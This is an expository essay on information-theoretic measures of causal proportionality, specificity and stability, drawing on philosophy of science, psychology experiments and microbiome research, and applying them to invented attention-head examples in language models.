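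Setting Red removes all the uncertainty about pecking, so its interventional mutual information is 1 bit. Setting Shade also removes all of it and also scores 1 bit. Setting Scarlet does much less. One time in eight the target is scarlet and the pigeon certainly pecks. Otherwise the target has one of seven other shades, three of them red, which leaves 0.985 bits of uncertainty. The score is therefore

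I(E; do(Scarlet)) = 1 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 0.985) ≈ 0.138 bits.

Mutual information is lower for Scarlet than for Red because Scarlet has too little detail, since "not scarlet" covers both crimson and blue. But it is the same for Shade as for Red, even though Shade has too much detail. To distinguish Shade from Red we need a second quantity, H(C | E), the uncertainty about the cause that remains after seeing the effect. If the pigeon pecks, the target could be any of four red shades, and if it doesn't, any of four others. Either way, 2 bits of uncertainty remain for Shade, which is its surplus detail, and none remain for Red.

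| Variable | I(E; do(C)), bits | H(C \| E), bits | Ratio of mutual information to joint entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scarlet | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.10 |
| Shade | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |

The ratio in the last column is the measure that Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, propose for proportionality:

PROP(E; do(C)) = I(E; do(C)) / H(C, E).

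The joint entropy H(C, E) is the sum of the mutual information, H(E | do(C)) and H(C | E), so the ratio is 1 only if both conditional entropies are zero. Gebharter and Eronen match these entropies to Woodward's 2010 clauses, with a low H(E | do(C)) satisfying clause (a) and a low H(C | E) satisfying clause (b). Someone who accepts Woodward's revision has no reason to count H(C | E), and Red and Shade tie without it.

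Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz had already used the same quantities in 2017. As Gebharter and Eronen describe it, the 2017 proposal was to look for the cause with the highest mutual information and the lowest H(C | E), without combining the two in one number. In the pigeon case both proposals select Red, which is best on both measures. They differ when no variable is best on both. If only Scarlet and Shade were available, Shade would be more informative and Scarlet would have less surplus detail. The 2017 proposal doesn't settle which matters more, whereas the ratio ranks Shade higher, at 0.33 to Scarlet's 0.10.

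PROP also equals 1 minus the normalised variation of information, which Bourrat proposed as a measure of one-to-one specificity. Proportionality and one-to-one specificity have different histories in philosophy, but on these measures they are the same number, so a ranking that used both would count it twice.

The score also depends on how one describes the effect. Gebharter and Eronen consider four equally likely low-level states, such as brain states, each of which produces its own low-level effect. They group both the causes and the effects into pairs. For the grouped effect, the grouped cause scores 1 and the detailed cause 0.5. For the detailed effect, the scores are swapped. Other probabilities can reverse either result, so they conclude that no philosophical argument can show in advance which level will be more proportional.

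This is a serious limitation for neural networks. Suppose that, on one text, a researcher can set an attention head to any of 1,000 equally likely outputs, half of which make the model produce one word and half another. The head scores 1 / log₂ 1,000, or about 0.10, if the researcher describes it by its exact output, but it scores 1 if the researcher groups the outputs by the word they produce. Any component that fully determines the effect can get a perfect score this way. Proportionality can therefore rank descriptions of one component, but it can rank different components only if the researcher describes them all by the same rule.

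### Scarlet or cyan, red or tickled

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that Woodward's 2010 formulation cannot even favour red over scarlet. A variable might have just two values, scarlet and cyan (a greenish blue). The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, and both clauses hold, just as they do for Red. For almost any event, one can construct a similar variable by pairing the exact state of affairs that led to it with another exact state that would have led to a different outcome. An explanation can then be as fine-grained as one likes and still count as proportional.

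A natural repair is to require that the values of the cause cover all the possibilities, a condition Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity. This rules out the scarlet–cyan variable, which omits every other colour. But the pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with electricity. A variable whose values are "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" covers more possibilities than Red does and still matches the effect one-to-one, so it is the better explanation by the repaired standard.

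The standard would reject "there were more foxes last season" as an explanation of a shortage of rabbits. It would favour "there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens", which gives almost no information about what happened. Franklin-Hall concludes that demanding stability would not help, because one can write the required background conditions into the variable as well.

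The information measures deal with half of this objection. The scarlet–cyan variable gets a perfect PROP score only if the experimenter never shows the other six shades. If every candidate variable must cover the same eight shades, this one needs a third value, "some other colour". Its mutual information is then 0.25 bits and its PROP score 0.14, far below Red's score of 1.

They do nothing about the other half. Suppose the experimenter also tickles the pigeon on half of the trials, regardless of colour, and the pigeon pecks if it sees red or feels the tickle, so that it now pecks three-quarters of the time. Red scores 0.21 on PROP, while the lumped variable "red or tickled", which is Franklin-Hall's nearly vacuous explanation, scores 1. Colour and tickling kept as two variables provide the same 0.81 bits of information about pecking as the lumped variable, but the pair scores only 0.41,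 because one cannot tell from a peck whether the pigeon saw red, was tickled, or both.

Blanchard replies that, on Woodward's theory, an explanation should identify interventions that would have changed the outcome, and need not be exhaustive. The explanation in terms of red contains everything in the scarlet–cyan explanation, since changing the target to cyan is one way of making it not red, and it adds information about the other colours. The lumped explanation does not contain everything in the red one. It implies that the pecking would have stopped if the target had not been red and nobody had fed or tickled the pigeon, but not that changing the colour alone would have been enough, because it leaves open whether a tickle caused the pecking.

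The difference is that scarlet and crimson are alternatives, because a target cannot be entirely both, whereas a red target and a tickle are distinct, because either can occur with or without the other. Merging distinct conditions hides which of them an experimenter would have to change. Blanchard limits the point to explanations of single events, and accepts that a list of every possible trigger is a perfectly good answer to why pigeons peck in general.

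Woodward reaches a similar conclusion from experimental practice. An experimenter can vary colour and tickling independently, and a blindfold would block the effect of colour without blocking that of the tickle. Colour and tickling should therefore be separate variables, each with its own arrow to pecking in a causal diagram. The variable that combines them omits what would happen if only one route failed, so it does worse under the revised formulation.

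Both replies require a way to distinguish one route or intervention from another. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes that Woodward's proposal still needs precise criteria for this, and that Blanchard's might count many ordinary causes as improperly lumped. The problem is milder in a neural network, at least for attention heads, because a researcher can set the output of one head in a layer without changing the others. If either of two such heads is enough to produce a word, Woodward's rule keeps them as two variables, even though "at least one of the heads is active" would get the higher PROP score.

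### Detail that nobody needs

In the pigeon example, replacing Shade with Red loses no information about pecking. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, point out that people often ignore details that make a difference. Suppose that smoking 20 Marlboro cigarettes a day for ten years carried a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking 20 of another brand. A variable that included the brand would be more informative about cancer. But anyone who wants to avoid lung cancer should not smoke at all, and for that purpose "smoker or non-smoker" is enough. Choosing the simpler variable is lossy compression, which shortens a description by discarding some information.

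Kinney and Lombrozo treat the 2017 measure of proportionality as mutual information alone. On that reading, proportionality can never favour lossy compression, because merging values of a cause never increases its mutual information with the effect. They conclude that Woodward must either explain why people are wrong to compress in this way or allow for it in his account.

In a comment on their post, Woodward answered that he meant the pigeon and the gas as cases of compression with practically no loss. He described proportionality as an ideal that holds other things being equal, and found it plausible that people trade it off against other aims. A general claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer" applies to more situations than a claim about one brand of cigarette, and it is easier to learn, remember and pass on. But he doubted that there is one correct rate for trading such aims against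 each other, and asked what one could say in a theory if everyone's rate were different.

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, developed such a theory and tested it. They measure the loss from replacing a detailed variable C with a coarser one, Ĉ (here the hat marks the coarser variable, not an intervention), as

loss = I(E; do(C)) − I(E; do(Ĉ)).

In the first experiment, 450 adults read about a made-up insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, larvae of the "Bricofly" grew up in tanks that were warm or cold and humid or dry. Blue wings developed in 70% of the larvae in warm, dry tanks and in 1% of those in cold tanks. Each group of participants read a different figure for warm, humid tanks: 70%, 85% or 98%. Ignoring humidity lost 0, 0.01 or 0.06 bits of information, respectively. Participants then rated how good it would be to include various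 claims in a summary. Two of these claims were that a warm tank causes blue wings and that a warm, humid tank causes them.

When ignoring humidity lost no information, the shorter claim got the higher average rating. At a loss of 0.01 bits there was no significant difference, and at 0.06 bits the detailed claim got the higher rating. The share of participants who rated the shorter claim strictly higher fell from 36% with no loss to 21% at 0.01 bits and 10% at 0.06 bits. In a second experiment, where people rated the shorter claim before they saw the others, the shares were 39%, 10% and 2% for losses of 0, 0.04 and 0.11 bits. The preference for brevity is therefore real but modest, since most participants did not rate the shorter claim strictly higher even when it lost no information.

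People may instead have been judging how much each cause raised the probability of blue wings compared with its absence. In a third experiment, Kinney and Lombrozo changed this contrast while keeping the information loss at zero, and the preference for the shorter claim stayed about the same. When they kept the contrast fixed and increased the loss, the preference reversed.

Gebharter and Eronen's ratio, unlike mutual information alone, can favour lossy compression, because it penalises surplus detail. But here it favours compression too strongly to match the ratings. For the group who read the figure of 98%, temperature alone scores 0.46 on PROP and temperature with humidity scores 0.30, although participants preferred the detailed claim. They rated individual claims, not whole variables, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support penalising detail as heavily as the ratio does.

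The rest of the theory concerns what people need the information for. Kinney and Lombrozo imagine someone stocking a pharmacy with headache medicines. Medicines with Type-1 Reptol help 85% of patients, those with Type-2 Reptol help 70%, and those with either type of another ingredient, Psylo, help 1%. These are the same percentages as in the middle Bricofly group, so ignoring the type again loses about 0.01 bits. The type is irrelevant if the person wants to stock every medicine that helps at least half of patients, but it matters if they want only those that help at least 80%, because Type-1 Reptol medicines meet that threshold and Type-2 medicines don't.

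To calculate what the lost detail is worth, they compare the best results the person can expect with and without it:

value of lost information = V(C) − V(Ĉ), where V(C) = Σ p(c) max E(u | a, c).

Here u is how good the outcome is for the person, E(u | a, c) is its expected value if they choose action a after learning c, and the maximum is over the available actions. Suppose each correct decision about a medicine is worth one point and the four kinds are equally common. With the 50% threshold, someone who knows only the main ingredient always decides correctly, so the lost detail is worth nothing. With the 80% threshold, they are right about Psylo but wrong about one of the two Reptol medicines. They average 0.75 points instead of 1, a loss of 0.25 points, although the loss in bits is the same as before. The two kinds of loss are the same in the special case where the person's only aim is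 to predict the effect and their reward for accuracy is logarithmic.

Three further experiments looked at how people evaluate, produce and represent causal claims when they have a decision to make. As the theory predicts, participants were more willing to give up information that had no bearing on the decision. Their preferences alone don't show that they are right to discard it, but the pharmacy calculation gives a reason to think they are. The calculation also makes the right amount of detail depend on someone's goals, which Woodward wanted to avoid. For example, an engineer who only wants to stop a language model from producing a particular name could ignore differences in a head's output that a researcher would need to predict the probability of every possible next word.

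## Gut microbes and stomach ulcers: stability and causes compared on all three dimensions

A cause can have a well-chosen description and still produce its effect only in unusual conditions. *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally* (Bourrat, 2021) illustrates stability with two genetic causes of disease. One mutation causes fever and rigid muscles, but only under general anaesthesia. An abnormality on the fourth chromosome causes Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, in nearly every environment, so its relationship to the disease is far more stable.

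### Stability and the range of invariance

Philosophers sometimes call stability "invariance", but they also use that word for the range of values of a cause over which a relationship holds. For example, the distance a spring stretches is proportional to the force on it, until the force becomes too great and the spring breaks. A stronger spring has a wider range of invariance because the relationship holds for greater forces. Stability concerns whether the relationship also holds when other conditions, such as temperature, change. Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz separated the two ideas in 2017, and Bourrat follows their usage. A researcher could test an attention head's range of invariance by scaling its output up and down on one text, and its stability by making the same change on many texts.

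Bourrat argues that range of invariance differs from fine-grained influence, although Pocheville and colleagues linked the two closely. Bourrat's invented example has two genes that affect hair, each with six equally likely variants. In the first gene, two variants produce straight hair, two wavy and two curly, so the gene's interventional mutual information with hair type is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In the second, one variant produces straight hair, one kinky, two wavy and two curly, which gives 1.92 bits. The second gene has more fine-grained influence, but its variants are spread less evenly across hair types.

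To measure this evenness, Bourrat starts from pointwise mutual information,

pmi(e; do(c)) = log₂ [p(e | do(c)) / p(e)],

which is the number of bits that one setting of the cause gives about one outcome. Interventional mutual information is the average over all settings and outcomes. Bourrat instead takes a separate average for each setting and calculates the standard deviation of these averages, which shows how much they vary. After doing the same for each outcome, he takes the mean of the two standard deviations. The gene with three hair types scores 0, meaning no variation, because every variant gives 1.58 bits. In the other gene, the variants for straight and kinky hair give 2.58 bits and the rest give 1.58, so the score is 0.47 (Bourrat gives 0.91, which does not follow from his formula).

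This measure is quite different from the range of a spring. A switch with no wires attached would also score a perfect 0, because each of its settings gives the same amount of information, namely none. The measure also treats values as labels with no order or size. Bourrat imagines that the size of a settlement, from hamlet to metropolis, determines which of five levels of happiness its residents report. All 120 ways of pairing the five sizes with the five levels score 0, whether happiness rises steadily with size or rises and falls irregularly. An attention head's output is numerical, but this measure can't show whether doubling the output doubles its effect.

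### Beans and peas

Bourrat leaves stability to Pocheville and colleagues. They distinguish a background condition's direct influence on the effect from its influence on the relationship between the cause and the effect, and they measure both with information theory.

Suppose a gardener soaks half of some seeds before planting them. Half of the soaked seeds and half of the dry ones go into a warm room, and the rest go into a cool room. The following shares germinate:

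| | Warm, soaked | Warm, dry | Cool, soaked | Cool, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Peas | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

On average, soaking raises germination from 30% to 70% for both plants. For beans, it adds 40 percentage points in either room. Warmth also helps beans, but it doesn't change the effect of soaking. For peas, soaking adds 80 points in the warm room and nothing in the cool one. Peas average 50% germination in each room, so temperature has no overall effect on them, but it determines whether soaking works.

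The same contrast appears in bits:

| | Beans | Peas |
|---|---|---|
| Soaking, both rooms together | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Temperature, both treatments together | 0.119 | 0 |
| Soaking, warm room only | 0.147 | 0.531 |
| Soaking, cool room only | 0.147 | 0 |

Anyone who looked only at the top row would think that soaking was equally good for both plants. Soaking and temperature together also provide the same amount of information in each case, 0.266 bits, which divides into two parts:

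I(E; do(C), do(B)) = I(E; do(B)) + I(E; do(C) | do(B)).

Here C is soaking, B is temperature, and the last term is the average of soaking's scores in the two rooms. The parts are 0.119 and 0.147 bits for beans, and 0 and 0.266 bits for peas.

Comparing the scores for each background separately can still miss a complete reversal. The downstairs switch of the staircase lamp scores 1 bit whichever way the upstairs switch is set, although "up" means "on" in one case and "off" in the other. Subtracting the score for all backgrounds together from the average of the separate scores helps to catch such reversals. The difference is 1 bit for the lamp, 0.147 for the peas and 0.028 for the beans. It is not quite 0 for the beans because knowing the temperature makes germination more predictable, which makes the effect of soaking easier to detect. A small difference therefore doesn't prove instability,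 and the percentages are worth checking too.

### Breadth and guidance

"Soaking makes peas germinate" is an unstable generalisation that can be improved in more than one way. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that "stability" covers two separate virtues.

One generalisation is broader than another if it holds in all the same background conditions and in some others too. For example, "this gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping" because it also holds for people who can't afford to bungee-jump, or live too far from anywhere that offers it, but can still drive recklessly. Choosing a cause closer to the effect can also increase breadth. Pregnancy sometimes leads to a blocked artery in the lung by causing a blood clot, but smoking and birth control pills can cause clots too, so the link from clot to blockage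 holds in more circumstances than the link from pregnancy to blockage.

Guidance means stating the conditions on which a relationship depends. High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease, while high-density cholesterol is largely harmless. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" are true of the same patients, but only the second claim excludes the harmless kind. Likewise, "soaking makes peas germinate in a warm room" gives more guidance than "soaking makes peas germinate", even though adding the condition doesn't make soaking work in more places.

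Blanchard and colleagues connect breadth and guidance to different ideals of explanation. Breadth suits the view that a good explanation shows the event would have happened even in somewhat different circumstances. Guidance suits the view that an explanation should include as much as possible of what the event depended on. On the second view, Newton's laws explain how long an object takes to fall from the Tower of Pisa better than Galileo's law of free fall does, because they also show how the time depends on the mass of the Earth.

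A researcher who reports that an attention head matters "when a name occurs twice" helps readers predict when it will matter, but doesn't increase the number of texts it affects. Ranking heads by stability would mean comparing how broad their effects are. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is easy only when one relationship holds wherever the other does and in other circumstances too. If one head matters in stories and letters and another in letters and computer code, neither is broader by this definition, so ranking them would require deciding how much each kind of text should count.

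### Lizards with sore antennas

People seem to care about stability even when it doesn't change the average effect. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, asked 182 adults to imagine being scientists on another planet. In one story, some lizard-like "zelmos" ate yona plants and others did not. Sore antennas were about 40 percentage points more common among those that ate the plants.

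Participants then saw a larger experiment in which half of the zelmos had drunk salty water and half fresh. In the stable version, eating yonas raised the share of zelmos with sore antennas by 36 points in one group and 38 in the other. In the unstable version, it raised the share by 83 points with salty water and 1 point with fresh. The unstable relationship was slightly stronger on average, but participants were clearly less willing to agree that it was causal. The results were similar for claims about zelmos in general, claims about a single animal, and claims worded as explanations.

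The unstable relationship also held for only half of the zelmos, so participants might have been objecting to that. In a second experiment with 393 adults, Vasilyeva and colleagues varied how many animals lived in the condition where the plants had an effect (30%, 50% or 70%) while keeping the average effect at 31 points. Participants still preferred the stable relationship, and the size of the preference did not differ significantly between the three groups.

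Another possible explanation is that saying "eating yonas causes sore antennas" is misleading if one knows that the water matters. The researchers therefore also asked how likely it was that any causal relationship existed, and how strong it was. Stable relationships again got higher ratings, but by a smaller margin, so misleading wording probably explains only part of the preference. None of the claims in these two experiments mentioned the water, so the results don't show whether participants would have endorsed a more informative claim that did.

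In a third experiment, a vitamin supplement increased bone density, either in everyone or only in people with one variant of a gene. Participants did not know which variant they had, so their expected benefit was the same in both versions. Vasilyeva and colleagues still found evidence that people treat stable relationships as better guides to action. This preference is hard to justify by expected benefit alone, but it would make more sense for someone who expected to reuse the information in conditions they could not foresee.

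### One bacterium and a thousand

Philosophers of biology have also used stability, specificity and proportionality together to assess real research. In *How Causal are Microbiomes?*, Lynch, Parke and O'Malley (2019) compared the claim that one bacterium causes ulcers with claims that the whole gut microbiome causes obesity and affects mental health. The gut microbiome is the community of around 40 trillion microorganisms in the intestines, which belong to at least a thousand species-like groups.

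Until the 1980s, doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers and prescribed drugs that reduced it, which controlled the ulcers but rarely healed them. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall then found the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in every patient they examined with an ulcer of the duodenum, just below the stomach, and in three-quarters of those with an ulcer in the stomach itself. Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflammation that can lead to ulcers, but he didn't develop an ulcer, and his symptoms went away before he had any treatment. Killing the bacterium with a combination of drugs cured patients permanently, which was more convincing evidence that it caused ulcers.

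Lynch and colleagues also considered *Clostridium difficile*, a dangerous gut infection that doctors can treat by transplanting faeces from a healthy donor. Their verdicts were roughly as follows:

| Causal claim | Specificity | Stability | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H. pylori* causes ulcers | Weak | Weak | Better than rival explanations |
| The microbiome causes obesity | Low | Low | Poor |
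| The microbiome affects anxiety and depression | Low | Probably very low | Poor |
| A whole transplant cures *C. difficile* | Poor | High | Poor |
| A few bacteria in the transplant cure *C. difficile* | Good | Expected to be high | Good |

*H. pylori* is far from the one-to-one ideal of specificity, because most infected people have no symptoms and some people get ulcers without the bacterium. Lynch and colleagues consider the relationship unstable because only about 20% of infected people in Western countries develop an ulcer, and diet affects who does. They also mention that infection is much more common in Africa than in Oceania, but this is weaker evidence of instability, because how often a cause occurs doesn't show how reliably it produces its effect. The many infections without symptoms lower the bacterium's scores for both specificity and stability, so adding the two scores would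 count much the same fact twice.

*Helicobacter pylori* does better on proportionality. Excess acid is consistent with duodenal ulcers, but patients with stomach ulcers tend to produce less acid than normal. Stress comes too early in the causal chain and has many other effects. The immune response is a very stable cause because it is involved in ulcers across a wide range of conditions, but the term covers so many different processes that it explains little.

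The evidence on obesity came mostly from transplanting gut microbes into germ-free mice, which have no microbes of their own. Mice that received microbes from obese donors became obese, while those with lean donors stayed lean. But the transplants did not cause obesity in mice on a low-fat diet, and germ-free mice on a high-fat diet gained weight even without a transplant. Studies in humans have linked obesity to both higher and lower levels of the same large group of bacteria.

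The low specificity is partly a product of the experiments. Researchers sorted the animals into "obese" and "lean", although weight varies continuously. An effect with two values limits specificity to at most 1 bit, however finely the microbes control weight. Recording only whether a language model's answer is right or wrong puts the same limit on every attention head's score. One-to-one specificity is also low, but because obesity has many causes and researchers have linked the microbiome to dozens of other conditions, from asthma to migraine.

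Lynch and colleagues see proportionality as a particular problem. A transplant moves a whole community of microbes, including viruses, but its effects don't show that the whole community matters. One team traced the prevention of obesity to a single family of bacteria, and more narrowly to a protein that these bacteria produce. In mental health research, the claim that "the microbiome" affects "depression" often describes both the cause and the effect too broadly. Experimenters often give mice a few strains of bacteria, which may not change the rest of the microbiome, and measure depression by how long a mouse swims in a beaker before it floats.

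Lean (2019), in *Can Communities Cause?*, defended treating the whole microbiome as a cause, suggesting that it can have emergent effects on health, meaning effects that arise from the community as a whole. Lynch, Parke and O'Malley (2020), in *Microbiome causality*, replied that they did not think microbiomes and their hosts interact through emergent causation. If several bacteria had an effect only in combination, like the two switches of the staircase lamp, the combination would be a more proportional cause than any one of them. It could still be a small part of the microbiome, though, and experimenters would have to transplant different subsets to find out.

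### Oftedal's objection

In a comment on the 2019 article, the philosopher Gry Oftedal accepted that specificity, proportionality and stability mark relevant differences between the roles causes play, but objected to using them as general criteria for a strong or good explanation. One reason, which Lüchinger takes up, is that they may conflict with the size of a cause's effect.

The ulcer case supports the objection. *H. pylori* is weak on two of the three properties, yet doctors accept it as the main cause because removing it cures the disease. The transplant for *C. difficile* is also weak on two, yet it is a very good treatment. Lynch and colleagues had already partly accepted this point in their original article, where they wrote that successful treatments may not match the best causal explanation and that philosophers need to do more work on how the three properties trade off.

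They could fairly answer that a treatment and an explanation have different purposes. A doctor with a dying patient can use the whole transplant, while a biologist who wants to know why it works needs to find the bacteria responsible. This is a good defence of proportionality, which in every case they examined gave a useful reason to look for a smaller part. It is a weaker defence of stability, because although it is worth reporting that diet affects who gets an ulcer, this doesn't make *H. pylori* a worse explanation for the patients whose ulcers it did cause.

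The objection is a strong reason not to combine the three scores into one ranking of relevance. It leaves the measures intact and does little damage to Woodward's position, since he claims only that specific and stable relationships offer a different kind of control. To see the problem with a single ranking, suppose that ablating one attention head lowers the probability of the right word by 0.80 on one text in twenty and has no effect on the others, while ablating a second head lowers it by 0.04 on every text. Their average effects are the same, and the second head is much more stable. But an explanation of the model's answer on one of the rare texts should start with the first head, so a ranking would have to report separately the size of each head's effect and the texts on which it occurs.

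## A switch head and a name head: specificity calculated for a small network

The conflict that Lüchinger found between bits and size of effect can also arise between attention heads. An invented language model with only two heads answers questions such as "Who wrote the letter?" The pairs of heads discussed below are also invented. The name head carries one of four equally likely names. The switch head is on for 90% of prompts, and the model then outputs the name head's name. For the other 10%, the switch head is off and the model outputs "no answer".

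The structure is the same as in the transcription example, with the name head in the place of DNA and the switch head in the place of polymerase. The scores are therefore the same as for an enzyme that is present 90% of the time:

I(E; do(Name)) = 0.9 × log₂ 4 = 1.8 bits

I(E; do(Switch)) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits.

The name head's specificity is nearly four times the switch head's. But the switch head matters more in an ablation test on prompts where the switch is on and the model always gives the right name. Turning the switch off cuts accuracy from 1 to 0. Freezing the name head at one name cuts it only to 1/4, because the frozen name is still right for a quarter of the prompts.

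### Why the rankings disagree

Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describe the same conflict using a lottery. Winning greatly increases what someone spends, so the effect of winning, measured as the average difference between winners and everyone else, is large. But hardly anyone wins, so knowing whether a random person has won gives almost no information about their spending, and the lottery's effect on the population is close to 0 bits.

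Schamberg and colleagues also propose a measure for a single setting of a cause:

effect of c = Σ p(e | do(c)) log₂ [p(e | do(c)) / p̄(e)],

where p̄(e) is the probability of outcome e when someone sets the cause at random. The measure compares what follows from one setting with what would follow from a random one. In the two-head network it gives:

| Setting | How often it occurs | Effect (bits) |
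|---|---|---|
| Name head carries a particular name | 25% for each name | 1.80 |
| Switch on | 90% | 0.15 |
| Switch off | 10% | 3.32 |

Turning the switch off has the largest effect of any setting, but the switch is off so rarely that its weighted average is only 0.469 bits. Each head's weighted average is its interventional mutual information, so the table contains everything in the original scores and also shows where the ablation result comes from.

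Accuracy also can't fall by more than 1, while specificity in bits has no fixed upper limit. If there were 1,000 possible names instead of four, the name head's score would rise from 1.8 to about 9 bits. Freezing it would cut accuracy to 0.001, still slightly above the 0 that results from turning off the switch head.

A different kind of ablation would have reversed the experiment's result. If the experimenter replaced each head's output with its output on a randomly chosen prompt, the name would still be right a quarter of the time, and the switch would stay on nine times in ten. Accuracy would therefore fall by 0.75 for the name head but only 0.10 for the switch head. Random replacement weights each setting by how often it occurs, much as mutual information does. Replacing the switch head's output with its average might reduce accuracy even less, since the average is close to "on".

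Which ranking is more useful depends on the question. The name head is the better place to start when explaining why the model answered "Alice" and not "Bob", and the switch head is better when explaining why it answered at all. The effect can be split the same way. Only the switch head provides information about whether the model answers (0.469 bits), and among the prompts the model does answer, only the name head provides information about which name it gives (2 bits). In a real network, however, a researcher may not know in advance which contrasts to separate.

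### Heads that work in pairs

Two more invented networks show how a head's score can depend on another head. In one of them, the model gives the right name if at least one of two heads, A and B, is on. An experimenter sets A on or off with even odds. If B is always on, A makes no difference and scores 0 bits. If B is on half of the time, the model is right three-quarters of the time, so there are 0.811 bits of uncertainty about whether it will succeed. Setting A on removes all of it, while setting A off leaves 1 bit, because everything then depends on B. The score is

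I(E; do(A)) = 0.811 − (1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1) ≈ 0.311 bits.

If B is always off, A scores one bit. A itself is the same in these cases. When both heads are on for a text, ablating either one alone has no effect, but ablating both makes the model fail. Some heads in GPT-2 back each other up in roughly this way.

In the other network, the model gives the right name if exactly one of the heads is on. This is an exclusive-or, like the staircase lamp, and A scores 0 bits if B is on half of the time. Ablation handles this pair better, because turning A off changes the outcome on every text where A was on.

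If both heads are on half of the time, independently of each other, the scores are:

| | Either head is enough | Exactly one must be on |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A, B unknown | 0.311 bits | 0 bits |
| Setting A, B known | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Setting both | 0.811 bits | 1 bit |
| Texts where turning A off changes the outcome | 25% | 50% |

Measuring A alone in bits makes it look more important in the first network, and ablating it makes it look more important in the second. Measuring heads in pairs would reveal both arrangements. The smallest GPT-2 has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is manageable, but it has 487,344 groups of three, and heads may also interact in larger groups.

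### Information flow

Measures of this kind existed before philosophers applied them to specificity. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) starts from how hydrologists trace water by adding dye to a river. Similarly, one could add random noise to one part of a system and look for traces of it elsewhere. Because the noise is generated independently of the system, any mutual information between it and another part must be due to causal influence.

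Ay and Polani's measure, information flow, equals interventional mutual information when the experimenter sets the cause to each value as often as it would naturally occur. They also define a version in which the experimenter fixes a third variable by intervention, which can detect influences that cancel out in ordinary use. In one of their examples, a variable W takes the value 0 or 1 at random, two others copy it, and a fourth outputs 1 only if the copies differ. The copies never differ, so the output is 0 whichever value the experimenter gives W. But if the experimenter also holds one copy fixed, W completely determines the output, and the information flow from W to the output is 1 bit.

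Fixing an intermediate variable can therefore increase information flow. For the same reason, we can't divide a model's behaviour among its heads by adding up the flow through each one.

### Causal information gain

Simoes and colleagues developed the proposal of Griffiths and colleagues into two formal quantities. Causal entropy is H(E | do(C)), and causal information gain is the uncertainty in the undisturbed system minus the causal entropy.

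An ice-cream shop example shows how causal information gain differs from ordinary mutual information. The shop's sales depend on the weather and on advertising. The number of people wearing shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, and advertising has only 0.41. But handing out shorts would not change sales, so the causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

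With the undisturbed system as the baseline, a real cause can score 0, as with the lever and the coin. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) proves that this score, the causal information gain, can even be negative. For example, suppose the switch head is on for only 10% of ordinary prompts, so that the model nearly always outputs "no answer" and the uncertainty about its output is 0.669 bits. If an experimenter sets the switch on for half of the prompts and off for the other half, the average uncertainty is 1 bit. The causal information gain is then 0.669 − 1 = −0.331 bits, although the switch fully controls whether the model answers.

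They also show that a cause can score higher for a distant effect than for the intermediate variable that transmits all its influence. In a layered network, a head could then appear to give more information about the final token than about the layer through which it acts. Neither problem arises if one sets the cause at random for the baseline too, as in the two-head network. The score is then an ordinary mutual information, which can't be negative or grow along a chain, so it is safer for comparing heads.

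### Noise in whole layers

*Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (2020), by Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, seems to be the first paper to apply such a measure to trained neural networks. It uses effective information, which Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced in 2003. Effective information is the interventional mutual information between two parts of a system when the experimenter makes every state of the first part equally likely. Marrow and colleagues replaced all the activations in one layer with independent random noise and calculated how many bits of information about that noise reached the next layer.

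The connections with the largest weights may not be the most informative ones. When a single connection links two neurons and the receiving neuron uses the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the connection transmits the most information at a weight of about 2.72. With a much larger weight, almost any disturbance pushes the receiving neuron close to 1, so its activation carries little information about the sender.

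When several neurons feed into the same target, their signals overlap and some information is lost. Marrow and colleagues add up what each connection would transmit on its own and call the total sensitivity. They then subtract the effective information of the whole layer and call the difference degeneracy. They followed these quantities while training small networks to classify irises and handwritten digits. Effective information changed most while the networks' errors were falling fastest. Extra layers that did not improve accuracy either stayed the same or gained sensitivity and degeneracy in about equal amounts.

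These scores describe the effects of layers and connections on the next layer only, so they do not rank neurons by their contribution to the network's answer. *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) adapted the method to score individual neurons and decide which ones to delete. It uses bell-shaped noise, which is closer to real data than uniform noise, and adds it only at the network's input. The resulting score reflects how well a disturbance travels through a neuron's connections, which is not quite the same as the effect of setting that neuron directly.

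### Estimating bits from real activations

The two-head network is easy to analyse because each head has only a few possible outputs. A real head outputs many numbers, 64 for each token in the smallest GPT-2, and each can vary almost continuously. If one of these numbers exactly determines another, the measured information between them increases as the measurement gets finer. Dividing the range into eight equally likely bins gives 3 bits, and 64 bins give 6, although the causal relationship is the same. Marrow and colleagues found that the number of bins changed the height of their curves but not their general shape. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same bins.

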